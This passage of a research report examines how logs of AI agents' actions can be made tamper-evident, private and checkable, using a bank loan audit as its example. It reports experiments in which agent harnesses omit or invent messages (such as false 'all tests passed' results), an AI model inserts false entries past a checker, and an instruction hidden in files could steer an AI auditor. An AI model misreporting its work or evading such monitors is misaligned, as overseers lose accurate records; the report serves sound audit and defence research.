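However, the bank can only open a field as a whole. The officer's reason mentions both the return to full pay, which the auditor needs to see, and the stroke, which she doesn't. To show her only the pay, the bank would have to create separate fields for the business reason and the family background before the officer starts typing.

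*Mandato* (2026) uses selective disclosure in a log for AI agents. Each record contains the attempted action, the permission that applied and the outcome, but only hash commitments to the sensitive details. If an agent paid an invoice, for example, the record could show that a rule allowed the payment without revealing the recipient's name. The operator can disclose the name later without storing personal data in bulk in the log.

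### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

Separating data from evidence also lets the bank erase data without breaking the hash chain. The bank encrypts the officer's reason and stores it outside the chain, which contains only a hash. Destroying the key, a method called crypto-erasure, makes every copy of the reason unreadable, including those in old backups. The chain still verifies because nothing in it has changed.

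*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working system that checks whether an AI agent may carry out an action, on a machine the agent cannot access, and adds every verdict to a hash chain. It stores messages and the details of actions in encrypted form. After the retention period, it clears the encrypted data, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction as a new event. Each row's hash covers the verdict and a hash of the content, but not the encrypted data, so the chain remains valid after the data is cleared.

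The digest is a weak point because aiAuthZ calculates it from the message alone. Suppose an officer instructs an agent to "Refuse application 48213" and the bank later erases the message. An attacker with the log can try "approve" and "refuse" with every five-digit number, and a laptop can test all 200,000 guesses in less than a second. He could not guess the officer's two sentences about the applicant's father word for word, but if he found a draft in an old e-mail, he could use the digest to confirm that the officer had sent exactly that text. Kodathala's 58 software tests cover erasure, but the paper doesn't describe a guessing attack or a salt.

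The verdicts may also contain personal data. When aiAuthZ blocks access to a file, it records the file's path as part of the reason. If the path includes an applicant's name, erasing the message doesn't remove the name.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a hierarchy of keys in *Agent Flight Recorder*. A master secret produces a key for each batch of events, which they call an epoch, and the epoch key produces a key for each event:

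Kₜ = HKDF(master, epoch t)

kₜ,ᵢ = HKDF(Kₜ, event i)

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and nobody can run it backwards. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three event keys and cannot use them to find the others. But if a court orders the operator to hand over an epoch key, the recipient can read the whole batch. The researchers therefore claim selective disclosure only for audits in which the operator cooperates.

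Their hierarchy makes erasure harder. Destroying the key to one event achieves nothing, because the operator can derive it again from the epoch key. The researchers say the operator has to destroy or replace the epoch key material. By the same reasoning, destroying the epoch key is not enough while the master secret survives, because the operator can use it to regenerate the epoch key. The permanent record also contains a hash of the unencrypted event. An event has many fields, so a stranger could rarely guess it, but a colleague who knew everything except the decision would need only two guesses.

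A bank could avoid these problems by giving each entry its own random key and salt.

| | aiAuthZ | Agent Flight Recorder | Random key and salt for each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| To erase an entry | Clear the encrypted data | Destroy or replace the keys above it | Destroy its key and salt |
| Copies in old backups | Readable while the master key exists | Readable while the master secret exists | Unreadable |
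| What stays in the chain | Hash of the content | Hash of the event | A commitment that nobody can open |
| Can an attacker guess the content? | Yes, if it is short | Yes, if he knows most of it | No |

A million 32-byte keys and a million 32-byte salts would take up 64 megabytes, so storage is not an obstacle. But the bank would have to guard them and keep them out of the backups that hold the encrypted entries.

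It could also erase the link between an entry and a person. Zieglmeier and Loyola Daiqui give people a new code for every entry, which is the hash of a public key that they use only once. Nobody else can tell that two codes belong to the same person, but a person can prove that an entry concerns her by signing a message with the matching private key. Zieglmeier, Loyola Daiqui and Pretschner (2023), in *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain*, built this into a system that records who has used employees' data. If everyone who holds the link deletes it, the entry stays on the blockchain but no longer identifies anybody. At the bank, one-time codes would stop the colleague with the staff rota, because he needs several entries under the same code. This may or may not count as erasure in law.

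### Proving that a reviewer saw every refusal

Selective disclosure works poorly for questions about many entries. Suppose the bank writes 20,000 entries a month and the auditor wants to know whether a reviewer saw every refusal. The bank would have to show her the decision and reviewer fields in all 20,000, and she would then know how often each officer refuses loans. With a zero-knowledge proof, the bank can convince her that a reviewer saw every refusal without showing her any of those fields.

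The bank has already published a commitment Cᵢ to the decision dᵢ and the reviewer vᵢ in each entry, using a random value rᵢ. V is the list of authorised reviewers. The bank then proves that it knows values for which

Cᵢ = Commit((dᵢ, vᵢ), rᵢ), and either dᵢ ≠ refuse or vᵢ is in V, for every i from 1 to 20,000

If every refusal has an authorised reviewer, the bank can always produce a proof that the auditor will accept, but its chance of doing so is negligible if even one refusal lacks one. The auditor learns only that every refusal has an authorised reviewer, so she doesn't find out how many refusals there were.

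A smaller problem shows how such a proof is possible. Suppose the lending software and the department that sends letters keep separate logs, and the auditor wants to know whether both recorded the same decision m. Each log contains a Pedersen commitment:

C₁ = gᵐhʳ and C₂ = gᵐhˢ

The numbers g and h are public, r and s are random, and all calculations use remainders after division by a large prime. When the auditor divides C₁ by C₂, the two copies of gᵐ cancel out and leave D = hˣ, where x = r − s. The bank therefore only has to show that it knows x, which it can do in four steps:

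1. The bank picks a random number k and sends the auditor A = hᵏ.
2. The auditor picks a random number e and sends it to the bank.
3. The bank replies with z = k + ex.
4. The auditor checks that hᶻ = A × Dᵉ.

The random k masks x in the reply, so she learns neither x nor the decision. If the two decisions differed, the copies of g would not cancel, and the bank could pass the check only by guessing e before it sent A.

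For the rule about refusals, software translates the statement into a list of additions and multiplications, called an arithmetic circuit. The bank then proves that its secret values satisfy the circuit. The auditor has to choose the statement carefully, because a proof of this one shows only that the log names a reviewer for each refusal. If the log also records how long each officer had the file open, she could ask for a proof that it was at least three minutes.

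### A system for secret court orders

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, built a system of this kind for American surveillance orders. Judges can order technology companies to give investigators data about a user, and often keep the order secret so that the suspect does not find out. In 2016, US law enforcement sent Google 27,850 requests for data, covering 57,392 accounts. The public had almost no way to tell whether the investigators followed the rules. The researchers mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who was accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

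In this design, the judge posts a commitment to each order on a public ledger, along with the date the order's secrecy ends. When investigators send a company a request, they post a commitment to the request and a proof that it matches a judge's order. A prosecutor who had forged an order could not produce this proof, because no judge would have posted a commitment to it. The company posts a commitment to the data it supplied and a proof that the order covered them. When the secrecy ends, the judge can open the commitment to the order so that anyone can check it.

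If investigators point to the order that matches their request, they could reveal which judge signed it and when. To avoid this, they can prove that the request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without identifying which one.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes |
| Time to produce a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Time to check a proof | A few milliseconds to 338 milliseconds |
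| Size of the key needed to produce proofs | Hundreds of megabytes |
| Time to add up figures from 1,000 judges | Less than 20 seconds |

Each type of statement needs its own keys, which take between a few seconds and a few minutes to create. Anyone who kept the random numbers used to create them could prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues want several institutions to create the keys together, so that nobody can prove false statements if at least one institution is honest and destroys its part. A bank should not be the only institution creating the keys for its own audit.

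The last row of the table gives measurements for secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their figures. Suppose one judge issued 7 orders and another issued 4. The first judge splits 7 into the random-looking numbers 52, 31 and −76, and sends one to each of three courts. The second judge does the same with 4, splitting it into −18, 40 and −18. Each court adds the two numbers it received. The results are 34, 71 and −94, which add up to 11, the total number of orders. No court can work out either judge's figure unless all three cooperate. The real system uses twelve appeal courts. Banks could use the same method to publish an industry-wide override rate without any bank revealing its own.

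The researchers simulated the judges and courts on one computer, so they tested how much computation the system needs but not whether busy judges would keep the records properly. The bank would need more computation, because its proof about refusals covers 20,000 commitments, whereas each of these proofs opened at most two. At three seconds per entry, the bank's proof would take about 17 hours. That is acceptable for a monthly audit, and newer methods should be faster. Frankle and colleagues used SHA-256 because it is common, although other hash functions are better suited to such proofs.

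Proving that credit model 3.2 calculated a 31% risk of default is harder, because the circuit has to contain the whole model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that the time and memory this takes still depend heavily on the model's design and the length of its input. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a framework that produces zero-knowledge proofs for auditors of AI systems. They conclude that full proofs are the right tool for audits on demand, where lighter methods cannot offer the same guarantees. A bank could apply this by proving a sample of scores when an auditor asks, rather than proving every score as the model produces it.

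### Checks that need judgment

An arithmetic circuit can check whether a reviewer's code is on a list, but it cannot decide whether "back on full pay since June" is a good reason to override the AI. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) studied checks that depend on an outside judgment or measurement. In one example, an employer wants to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, but only a physician who has read the medical records can say. The paper proves that no zero-knowledge method works for all such checks, even if the verifier has far more time than the check takes.

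The argument uses an enormous table. Each row stands for a possible secret record and contains random results of pass-or-fail tests. The prover claims to know a row in which every result is a pass. A dishonest prover could pick any row and pretend that its results were all passes. The verifier can detect this only by looking up the row's real results, but that requires naming the row, which is secret. The theorem rules out a general method but leaves open whether a particular check has enough structure for a private proof.

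The solution is for whoever makes the judgment to sign it. At the bank, an independent lending expert could read entry 5 and sign a statement that this override followed the policy. The bank could then prove to the auditor that it holds such a signature for every override that month, without showing her the entries. Chiesa and colleagues proved that signed answers make zero-knowledge checks possible for every computation of this type, given a standard assumption about hash functions. However, the expert still sees the files, and the auditor has to trust the expert to sign only honest answers.

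Secure hardware could replace the expert with a program. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot look into. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. The auditor can compare this hash with that of the published program to confirm that the right one is running. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses this approach to run safety tests on AI models without exposing the model or the test data.

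In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts an AI auditor in the protected area. The data owner first signs a list of hashes of all the files, so the owner cannot swap a file during the audit. An outsider then sends questions in ordinary language, and the AI searches the files and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Both sides sign a hash chain of what the AI read.

Checking a log without seeing it could help a regulator find unfair treatment of carers that a minimal log may hide. The bank could keep its full reasons, and the regulator could ask whether caring duties had counted against any applicant who was refused. Nobody outside the bank would read about an applicant's family, and the regulator would not need to choose the question before the decisions were logged.

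Rowstron tested the system on the code published with 21 computer science papers, asking questions such as whether the code did what the paper described. The audits took about 20 to 85 minutes. When he deliberately gave the system the wrong paper, it correctly answered no to both questions that depended on the paper in all 21 cases. The other three questions concerned only the code, such as whether it was production quality. Of the 63 answers to these, 18 changed when he swapped the paper, although the code was the same. A regulator should therefore hesitate to penalise a bank over one AI verdict on whether an officer's reasons were adequate.

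The test did not establish that the data stayed private. Rowstron's computer lacked the necessary hardware, so he emulated it. He also sent the code to an outside AI model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for analysis. A smaller model could run inside the protected area, but it would be less capable.

He also limits each session to about 40 questions. Each answer has four possible values and so reveals at most 2 bits, so a session reveals at most about 80 bits. That is far too little to reconstruct a company's code, but it can be enough to reveal a personal secret. For example, answering "Did the applicant in entry 5 have a father who suffered a stroke?" takes only one bit. For a judgment log, the bank or a neutral party would also have to reject questions about individuals.

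The bank could try to manipulate the AI auditor by hiding an instruction in the files, such as a sentence in a reason field that tells it to ignore missing reviews. Rowstron accepts that this might work. The signed record would preserve the planted sentence as evidence, but someone would have to suspect it and look.

Finally, everyone has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges this dependency and cites BadRAM, an attack in which a tampered memory module reports a false size, giving an intruder a second route into protected memory. Such an attack requires access to the machine, which is a particular concern if the machine belongs to the bank under audit. An auditor could insist on hardware in a data centre that the bank does not control, but then the entries would have to leave the bank.

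### New questions, lost keys and false entries

Critics of zero-knowledge proofs are partly right that the bank has to know the auditor's questions in advance. Engineers can write a new circuit years later and apply it to old commitments, but the log must already contain the relevant facts in a form that a circuit can process, such as a category for caring duties. If a dispute raises a question that no circuit can answer, a court can still order the bank to open entry 5, which it could not do if the bank had recorded less.

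Supporters of minimal logs will object that whoever obtains the full entries may obtain the keys as well. Zero-knowledge proofs reduce what auditors learn, but only erasure protects the data from everyone else.

If the bank loses the salts for entry 5, nobody can open the entry, although the chain will still verify. A bank with something to hide could lose them on purpose. The bank could guard against accidental loss, and against suspicion of deliberate loss, by splitting each secret among five parties so that any three can restore it. When the retention period ends, at least three of the five would have to destroy their shares to make the entry unrecoverable.

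False entries are a more basic problem, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that the committed data satisfy a rule even when the data are wrong. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) calls this the source-integrity gap. Frankle and colleagues concede that a match between the log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone". In their system, the investigators and the company watch each other, but they could collude to post matching false records or to post nothing. In aiAuthZ, the gateway holds a copy of each user's key, so its operator could forge a user's message. No proof can cover an event that is missing from the log.

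Secrecy can make false entries harder to notice. Suppose the bank invents 1,000 reviews the night before an inspection. An examiner who read them might see that they all used the same phrase, or that one officer had apparently reviewed 300 files in an hour. If she received only a proof that every refusal has a reviewer, the proof would be valid and she would see neither of these signs.

She can reduce this risk by combining the proof with a random sample. After the bank publishes its commitments, she picks 60 refusals, has the bank open them in full and asks the officers about each one. If 5% of the reviews were invented, the sample would include at least one about 95% of the time. The method exposes 60 applicants' files to her instead of the whole month's, but it works only if she can tell an invented review from a real one.

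## Whether an unaltered log is also complete and true

Suppose the bank's hashes match, its signatures are valid and the auditor's checkpoint confirms that nobody has altered entry 5. People disagree about how much this proves. Some treat such a log as an audit trail that an examiner can use to establish what happened. Others say it is only the bank's account, preserved as the bank wrote it.

Much of the technical work leans towards the first position. Ojewale and colleagues build their audit trail on an append-only, hash-chained store and suggest a signature from each writer as a stronger option. Nian and colleagues put signed logs at the top of their integrity scale, although they measure separately whether the log contains the relevant actions. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) goes further and lists completeness among the benefits of its design, in which the software that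 runs an agent signs a receipt for every use of a tool. The receipts can expose a language model that invents or leaves out a result, because the model does not write them. But if the software fails to record a tool call, there is no receipt for that call.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second position. It calls a record hearsay if only its writer vouches for it, after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what the party did. The courts' exception for routine business records would let a judge consider entry 5, but the entry could still be false.

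### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can check a claim about an AI system unless the claim is specific. It has to state the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our lending is careful" is too vague to check, but "An officer reviewed every refusal in March, as version 3 of the lending policy requires" could be checked once the bank names the records.

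The auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action and each one complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The paper uses a simple model to show when support is impossible. The audited party writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave actions out, but it never records an action it did not take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, is outside the audited party's control and accurately records whatever passes through it. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

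In the paper's example, an agent sends emails, and the policy requires a grant for each one. A grant is a permission issued by a separate authorization server. The agent may have sent only emails a and b, or it may also have sent a third, c, without a grant and left it out of its log.

| | The agent sent a and b | The agent also sent c |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with a grant | a, b | a, b |
| "Every email had a grant" | True | False |
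| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Hashes, signatures and checkpoint | Valid | Valid, and identical |
| Mail gateway's record | a, b | a, b, c |

The agent's log contains the same two entries whether or not the agent sent c. If an auditor has only that log, any fixed rule gives her the same verdict in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent c, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it did not, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

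Hash chains and signatures do not change this, because software calculates them from the entries, which are the same in both histories. A checkpoint held by an outsider does not help either, because it only records that the log has two entries, which is correct in both histories. More generally, if the agent could have committed another violation without changing any independent record the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported".

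### Why one exception is enough

The mail gateway's record does distinguish the two histories. If it contains c, the auditor knows that the email went out. She still needs the authorization server's list of grants and must know that it is complete, because otherwise the grant for c may have been lost. If the list is complete and has no grant for c, the claim is false, whatever other records are missing.

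Even a thousand emails with valid grants do not show that every email had one if another email could have bypassed the gateway. Financial auditors make a similar distinction between completeness, meaning that every event was recorded, and occurrence, meaning that the recorded events happened. To test completeness, they start with an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books.

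These results depend on the model's assumption that the independent writer is accurate and beyond the audited party's control. A gateway run by the bank's IT department may be beyond that control when an auditor investigates the lending team, but not when she investigates the board. The model also assumes that nobody invents entries, which may not hold. A loan officer might invent a violation to discredit a colleague, and a bank might invent reviews that make it look careful, though it has little reason to invent violations of its own.

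The verdicts are also stricter than a professional audit's. The paper sets aside sampling and the question of which errors are large enough to matter, whereas auditors look for reasonable assurance, which is less than proof. If an auditor tests the bank's software and finds that it cannot send a letter without first writing an entry, she has good evidence that the log is complete, but she could not have got that evidence from the log alone.

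### Records that agents' software writes

The proof shows that omissions can go unnoticed, but not how often they happen or whether a careful reader would suspect them. Dai and colleagues studied these questions in software for AI agents, mostly coding agents.

An audit covered the source code of 16 frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the software itself, in one case with a checksum, and the other 13 had no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company also found no checkable record and agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts, but no person rechecked them. The audit left out closed-source products, and a company that uses one of these frameworks may keep its own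 record outside it.

The researchers then gave aider, a programming agent, a hash chain over its own record and made it write false records. In 14 runs, it left out a reply from the language model. In another 14, it added a statement the model had never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because none had changed since aider wrote it.

### What readers notice

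Next, the researchers tested whether readers could spot altered records. They took 115 records and made a copy of each with one message removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could no longer pick the altered copy significantly more often than chance. A second model later picked the altered copy 61% of the time, so the alterations were not perfect. Three AI models and a panel of 20 people then read the records without knowing which were altered.

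| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it labeled so many records as altered. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 records, of which 100 are altered. At these rates, Gemini would flag 85 altered records and about 375 clean ones, so about four out of five of its warnings would be false. Claude would flag 49 altered records and about 47 clean ones, and miss the other 51.

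Omissions were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek whether aider's records were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Both models did better on the 14 records with invented test results, probably because those records showed no output from the tests. Claude flagged all 14 and DeepSeek flagged 11. A better model might catch more such inconsistencies, but no reader can find a missing message if nothing else in the record depends on it.

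The three models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a program. They named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. A log that nobody can verify is therefore still useful to an engineer who trusts whoever wrote it.

But the models overestimated how well their answers were supported. They had to quote the passages they relied on and mark which ones rested on something other than the agent's own words. Gemini marked 96% of its passages this way, while a mechanical check found 41%. Claude marked 87%, and the check found 69%. An auditor who uses an AI model to read a log should therefore not rely on the model's estimate of how strong the evidence is.

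### Comparing the log with a second record

The researchers' remedy is to have a second system, outside the audited party's control, keep its own record of the same events. An agent's harness has to send messages to the language model and act on a computer to do its work, so they recorded both. One program logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another logged every process that started and every file that changed.

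They then compared the two records with software that matches text, allowing a short list of exceptions for messages that a harness legitimately writes itself. A message only in the outside record is an omission, and a message only in the harness's record is an invention or a rewrite. This comparison found all 28 of aider's false records.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged as containing false entries |
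|---|---|---|
| Records that the rules' authors had not used to write them, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Rules fixed before the runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same rules, two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row looks better than it should because the researchers added some exceptions after reading those records. With only the exceptions they had named in advance, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. The second row is stronger evidence because they saved the rules and exceptions in their code repository, along with a hash, before the first run. They also confirmed that the rules were not too lenient to flag anything by comparing 199 clean records with the outside record of a different run. The check flagged all 199.

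The search for false entries flagged none of the 84 clean records, but the search for omissions flagged 15, all with real gaps that nobody had planted. The gaps came from SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent that the researchers ran as released. When the model asked to use several tools at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single request and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It also dropped some requests that contained a setting it did not accept. In all, 37 of the model's 412 tool requests were missing, and the gaps affected 19 of 28 runs.

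SWE-agent never carried out most of these requests, so the gaps mostly hid what the model had tried to do, not what it had done. An investigator may still need to know about the attempts, for example if an agent asked for a forbidden file before it asked for a permitted one. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from all the harnesses would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader could not tell these records from the sound ones.

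### Ways around the second record

The researchers also gave an AI model the matching rules and the outside record, and asked it to add one undetected false entry to each of 100 records. The model failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence, because the rule checked only whether the sentence existed somewhere. A bank could do the same by copying a real review into a case that nobody reviewed. The researchers then changed one line of the rule so that, in most cases, each genuine message counts only once. The new rule caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

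A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record. In 14 runs, the researchers set their harness to report any failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. A test failed in 11 of those runs. The log of messages contained the same falsehood as the harness's record, so comparing the two did not reveal it. The second program had logged the test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished successfully. This exposed all 11 cases, with no false alarms in 14 control runs.

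The checks cannot detect some changes. The result of an agent's final action never goes back to the model, so the outside record contains only that action's exit code. The checks also don't cover the instructions that the harness writes to the model. The study covered five harnesses and 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each, so it provides little evidence about a system that processes loans for years.

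The study also assumed that the operator who ran the outside record was honest, since a dishonest operator could rewrite both records. The model's provider may keep a copy that the operator cannot change. For the three harnesses in the main test, all 708 copies matched the outside record exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

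Other experiments use second records that are less independent. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, deleted all the tool calls from 48 records. A check for required tools detected the loss in only 24, because the other tasks did not require any tools. A second record, made as each tool finished, revealed the deletions in all 48. But both records came from the same process, so one fault could corrupt both. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places a recorder between an agent and its tools. Comparing the recorder's log with the agent's report can reveal, for example, that the agent reported a search in the Montreal region but actually requested Ashburn. The agent cannot write to this log, but the operator controls the recorder.

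### Refusing to act without an entry

Entries can also disappear because a computer crashes. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an agent may carry out an action. The system stores each decision in a hash chain before it answers, and gives no answer if it cannot store the decision. Shaw ran it 70 times while causing 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, network failures and full disks. In almost 156,000 requests, every decision that a client received was in the log.

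For comparison, Shaw changed a database setting so that the system could answer before the log entry was safely on disk. Across five test runs with a crash, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received. Every hash chain still passed verification, as it would if an administrator had cut off the end of the log.

The bank could apply the same rule by having its software store each entry before sending an offer or a refusal. The system would be fast enough, since on a laptop it typically handled 58.5 decisions a second for one organisation. At that rate, it could process the bank's 20,000 monthly entries in about six minutes.

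This method can create the opposite error, in which the log contains a decision that the client never received. This happened in 287 cases, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. A log entry for an approved loan would therefore not prove that the bank sent the offer. The method also covers only decisions that go through the system, so it would miss a loan that an officer approved by telephone. The operator could still switch it off.

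### A second writer for the loan log

The bank could find that telephone approval by comparing its log with records that others already keep. Suppose an outside company prints and posts its letters. The auditor could compare its record with the bank's log case by case, and four of the cases might look like this:

| Bank's log | Printing company's record | What the auditor should ask |
|---|---|---|
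| Refusal in case A | Refusal letter in case A | Nothing, since the records match |
| No entry for case B | Offer letter in case B | Who approved the loan? |
| Refusal in case C | No letter | Did the bank invent the entry, or is the letter late? |
| Approval in case D | Refusal letter in case D | Which record is wrong? |

Other organisations see different parts of the process.

| Possible second writer | What its record can expose | What it misses |
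|---|---|---|
| Printing company | Offers and refusals missing from the log | Decisions given only by telephone |
| Receiving bank | Loans paid out without an entry | Refusals |
| Credit reference agency | Applications the bank never logged | The bank's decision |
| Outside provider of the credit model | Recommendations missing from the log or changed in it | Cases decided without the model |

The records need a shared identifier. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an institution that used an agent to verify customers' identities. Its logs were good enough for engineers but could not be matched to individual cases. After the institution added the case number to every tool call, its internal auditors could reconstruct any case. Developers had to update each tool that did not support this. It therefore takes less work for a bank to put case numbers on its letters and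 payments from the start.

Hash chains are still necessary when there is a second writer. If the bank could edit its log freely, it could add the missing entry for case B as soon as it learned that an auditor had requested the printing company's records. An earlier checkpoint would show that the entry was new.

The second writer also has to be independent in practice. The printing company may not want to lose the bank's business, and in the Horizon case, two companies shared an interest in defending the same records. The auditor can reduce this risk by using several sources with different interests. For example, she could draw a sample of applicants from the credit agency's records and ask them what the bank said. However, none of these sources can show whether an officer read the file before deciding.

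### The cost to privacy

A strong objection from people who want less recording is that a second record can duplicate personal data. The outside record in the *Hearsay* study had to be 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and the researchers' own version took up 2.78 times as much space. If a bank copied this design, two companies might each hold a log that mentions the applicant's father's stroke, and either log could be breached.

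Zhao and colleagues propose that the second writer keep only the fields needed to apply the decision rule, with limits on who can access them and how long they are kept. To check whether every refusal has an entry, the printing company needs the case number, the type of letter and the date, but not the applicant's name, the officer's reason or anything about her father. The company already handles the letters, so keeping those three fields and deleting everything else would add little risk.

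With a record this small, the auditor can find missing entries and changed outcomes, but not changes to the wording of a letter. The printing company could make those changes detectable too by calculating a message authentication code for each letter, with a key that only it holds, and then deleting the letter. If the bank later shows the auditor a different letter, the code will not match. The officer's reason for the override never appears in a letter, so the auditor would still depend on the bank's account for that part of entry 5.

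### What evidence would settle the dispute

Under the model's assumptions, a log provably cannot establish its own completeness, and more data would not change that result. It is not yet known how often real logs omit or misstate important decisions, or whether a second record finds these errors at a reasonable cost. There is little evidence from systems in use. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a complete audit of a deployed system, and Zhao and colleagues have not tested their method.

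The most useful evidence would come from banks, insurers and public agencies that compared a year of AI-assisted decisions with outside records and published every mismatch. If an auditor drew 3,000 decisions at random from the outside records and found all of them in a bank's log, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 were missing. Similar results from many organisations would support the view that a sealed log is good enough for most purposes. But if a bank hid only a few embarrassing cases, a random sample would probably miss them.

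Zhao and colleagues suggest testing that situation by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and signing the shortened log again. Some auditors could then receive only the log, while others also received a second record. The experiment would measure how often each group reached the right verdict, how often it wrongly accused the operator and how long each check took.

The time matters because mismatches with innocent causes would be common. If 1% of the bank's 20,000 monthly entries failed to match because of late letters or mistyped case numbers, someone would have to investigate 200 cases a month. A trial at a working bank could show whether its staff can explain most of these quickly or would start to ignore them.

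## Whether a recorded approval proves that a person decided

A printing company's record can confirm that the bank sent the loan offer in entry 5, but not that the officer chose to send it. An examiner's only evidence of that choice is the line "approved by the officer at 14:02" in the bank's own log. The software wrote that line after registering a click in a session that somebody had opened with the officer's staff number, but readers usually take such a line as evidence of a person's judgment.

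The examiner might draw any of five conclusions from the line:

| Conclusion | Evidence that would support it | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used the officer's account | A sign-in record on a separate server | The server's administrator invented the record |
| The officer himself used it | A signature made with a key on his own device | He lent a colleague the device and its PIN |
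| He saw the action that the bank carried out | A signature covering the exact action and the text on his screen | He approved without looking |
| He understood it | A reason specific to the case, and enough time spent on the file | He pasted in the AI's explanation |
| He was free to refuse | Earlier refusals and what happened after them | Nobody wrote down the pressure on him |

Cryptography can provide good evidence of which account was used, who used it and what action they took, but no evidence of whether the approving officer understood the case or could have refused.

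### How an approval record becomes false

If several loan officers share one login, the log cannot show which of them approved a loan. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm's mail gateway shows four emails from an AI agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. A person could have used the same account, so an auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth. Even when an account belongs to one officer, a stolen password creates the same doubt.

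An approval can also be backdated. Suppose the bank sends the offer at 14:05, and at 16:30 the officer notices that the approval is missing and enters it with the time 14:02. An outside timestamp shows only the latest time the approval could have been made. To establish the earliest time, a separate server can create a new random number for each approval and require the officer to sign it. If the server created the number at 16:30, the officer cannot have signed it at 14:02.

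An AI agent can also supply the approval itself. Its harness usually displays the approval prompt and records the person's answer, so a compromised harness can record a "yes" that nobody gave. The agent may also treat a sentence in a document as proof that a manager has already agreed. Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attacks based on real incidents with agents. The models that completed the tests each refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks.

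Even a genuine approval can be attached to the wrong action. A loan officer may approve a loan of €12,000, and a bug or an attacker may then change the amount to €21,000. Brömme lists this mismatch among the threats that records of agents' work should help expose. A log that contains only "approved" and "offer sent" would not expose it.

### The emails tx-19 and tx-23

In the teaching case by Zhao and colleagues, an email to a press address has a confirmation but no grant, while another email has a valid approval. The firm's policy requires a grant for every external email with an attachment. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it on the authorization server before the agent sends the email. In March 2026, the agent sends two emails for a user named Alvarez.

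| Record | Email tx-19 | Email tx-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | Names grant g-5531 | Shows a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but no grant |
| Authorization server's log | Alvarez approved g-5531 at 10:02:11 for this recipient and attachment | No grant covers the email |
| Mail gateway's log | Delivered at 10:02:15 to that recipient, with the same attachment hash | Delivered to a press address, with the attachment hash in the agent's log |

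The three records of email tx-19 agree, and the agent controls only one of them, so the email complied with the policy. If the server's log is complete, email tx-23 broke the policy, and the firm's claim that all such emails in March complied with it is false.

Alvarez may still have clicked "yes" on tx-23 and wanted the document sent. The grant for tx-19 does not show that Alvarez had read the attachment.

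The agent's log lists no grant for a third email in the case, tx-31. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved the data to new storage, so an auditor cannot tell whether a grant existed. A firm that wants to prove its approvals therefore has to protect the server's log as carefully as the agent's. A log also cannot prove that it is complete, so approvals that only the audited party recorded cannot establish that a person approved every action.

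### Approval through a separate server

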